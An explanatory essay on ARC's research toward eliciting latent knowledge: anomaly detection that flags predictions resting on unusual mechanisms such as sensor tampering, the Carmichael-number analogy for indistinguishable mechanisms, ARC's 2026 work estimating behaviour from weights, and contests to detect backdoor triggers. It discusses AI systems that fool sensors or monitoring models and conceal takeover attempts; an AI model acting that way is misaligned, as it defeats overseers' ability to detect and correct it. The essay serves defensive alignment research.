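### ARC's move to anomaly detection

ARC changed its plans in 2022 but kept the worst-case goal. That November, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a method that looks for the normal reason why the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay on camera, then checks whether the same reason explains a new forecast. This method doesn't depend on penalizing bad reporters.

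Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but only because the robber built the fake to look like the diamond. The original explanation no longer applies, so the method should flag the plan. Gao's argument doesn't cover this approach because it depends on the predictor's internal workings.

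The owner may not know which of the predictor's reasons involve tampering, but she may be confident that tampering is rare in the training cases. ARC proposes using that confidence. Suppose one reason accounts for 60% of the cases where the diamond appears safe, another for 39.5% and a third for 0.5%, and the owner is sure that tampering accounts for at most 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of these cases must include the two common ones, but it can leave out the rare one. The method passes a new plan if its forecast depends on a common reason, and flags it if the forecast depends on the rare reason or on one that never came up in training.

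This can cause false alarms. If a thousand innocent reasons each accounted for 0.1% of the cases, the owner could leave out any one of them, so the method would flag them all. The problem is more serious if nobody tried to steal the diamond in training. When the system later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the method might flag the defence as it would tampering.

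ARC's suggested repair uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is there, but if a robber has tampered with both sensors, the readings agree because of the tampering. Tracing the two readings back to their common cause could distinguish a good defence from a hidden theft. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

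ARC does not cite an impossibility argument among its reasons for the move. The 2021 report had already named a version of this approach as its top candidate, which was to examine why the predicted observations are consistent with each other. Over the following year, ARC came to focus almost entirely on it. The failure of so many penalties in the contest may have encouraged the change, but ARC would then have been responding to particular counterexamples rather than to a claim that every penalty must fail.

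The new approach also had large gaps. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a new case has the same explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and third tasks should be possible. It had no simple account of why the second should be possible, and saw that task as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

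### Two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

ARC also looked for an obstruction that might defeat its new plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a predictor could produce the same forecast in two very different ways, with no efficient way to tell which one was responsible. Its closest example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. You pick a random number a smaller than n and calculate the remainder when you divide aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

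A number can pass the test either because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. Suppose we use the test to search for a large prime with some extra property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for plans where the diamond appears safe may return one that fools the cameras.

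Carmichael numbers aren't yet a counterexample to the claim that "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", because mathematicians have found tests better than the Fermat test that separate them from primes. ARC knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly different and nobody knew an efficient way to distinguish them. But people had the Fermat test for a long time before they found better tests, so a training process might also find something like the Fermat test without finding anything stronger. ARC guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

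ARC considers the methods in the 2021 report "complete non-starters" if training can't produce anything that recognizes tampering. They are all attempts to find a loss that rewards honest answers, and such a reward doesn't help if training can't find a reporter that can tell when the diamond is gone. Having humans study the predictor would fail for the same reason.

A builder might reply that such a predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is there, so this isn't a failure of ELK. ARC warns against using that reply too freely, because "knowledge" is still so vague that a builder could easily sweep every failure "into the gaps that we don't understand". An AI system that disempowered humanity without knowing it had done so would still be a disaster.

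This makes Christiano's complaint about murky cases less reassuring. The complaint is a good reason to doubt that anyone has refuted ELK as defined, but an impossibility argument based on a murky case might still show that solving ELK wouldn't keep the diamond safe.

ARC also considered what to do if some mechanisms can't be told apart. It could make the sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond. It could try to show that a system that deliberately tampers must be able to recognize tampering, even if its predictor can't. Or it could define "knowing what's going on" and test whether a particular AI system meets the definition. Each option adds an assumption that would let ARC continue the search, which suggests it would respond to an actual proof in the same way.

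### What ARC was doing in 2026

By 2026, anomaly detection was no longer central to ARC's work. One ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it was "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had managed to turn the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher was giving a personal view and said that many colleagues were still optimistic.

The main work had shifted to estimating how a network behaves from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without relying on samples of its behaviour. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs would have about a 0.1% chance of triggering one. An estimate based on how the model works might reveal the danger even if no test triggered a catastrophe, and developers could then train the model to reduce the risk.

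The plan relies on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that if a computation does something that would be wildly unlikely by chance, some structure in it explains why. Because the conjecture covers all computations, one clear exception would refute it. In that respect it is easier to attack than the claim that ELK is solvable, although ARC still has to define exactly what counts as an explanation.

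One kind of impossibility argument did influence this plan. ARC accepts that analysing a finished network's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had strongly obfuscated the network, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, which would give it more information than the finished network alone.

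The plan doesn't yet remove the original difficulty. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses using a second model to detect catastrophic outputs, but says that a smarter model might find ways to fool that second model, just as the vault owner's cameras might be fooled.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

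That figure includes a deadline and several other goals, so it isn't an updated estimate of whether ELK is solvable. Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which makes a one in ten chance worth pursuing. An argument that ARC will probably fail wouldn't change his mind, since he already agrees. He also sees a significant probability that, if the project is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. This is a much clearer test than "a long time without tangible progress", although failing it would count against ARC's present plan, not against every possible solution to ELK.

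In the comments, Christiano explained that the owner of such a system might detect a takeover attempt by asking it for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if she investigated. That probability should rise sharply when the attempt begins, unless the system could hide the takeover even from an investigation. He thought that answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants. To handle the remaining cases, ARC would have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe and not just to the observations, which was ELK's original purpose.

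### Training methods without a guarantee

Other researchers are working on methods that don't aim for a worst-case guarantee. For example, Harris and colleagues' method describes the evaluator to the model during training. Besides the addition problems, they tested it on political writing. They trained a language model on articles written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article's viewpoint labeled in the prompt. They then asked the model to write under a label it had never seen in training, "UNBIASED".

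An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with the labels shuffled. The shuffled-label result makes it unlikely that the improvement came just from adding text to the prompts. The original model, which had no training on slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the method reversed only part of the decline. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training articles and may have rated a familiar style more highly, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as an indication of direction rather than a precise measurement.

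The 2026 impossibility theorem doesn't make this improvement less useful. A developer with slanted data and no better option would rather have 64.8% than 49.8%, even without a guarantee about the next article. The experiment doesn't help much with worst-case ELK, though, because people can judge whether an article is balanced by reading it.

Anomaly detection can also be tested without a worst-case guarantee. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that worked very well on some tasks, but none that worked well on all. ARC had recommended such experiments in 2022 because it thought existing models already pose hard problems for anomaly detection but not hard instances of ELK. One suggestion was a contest in which the defender commits to a detection method before an attacker trains a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger. The defender then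 has to recognize the trigger when it appears. ARC thought that if defenders could reliably win, this would be meaningful evidence that we can tell different mechanisms apart.
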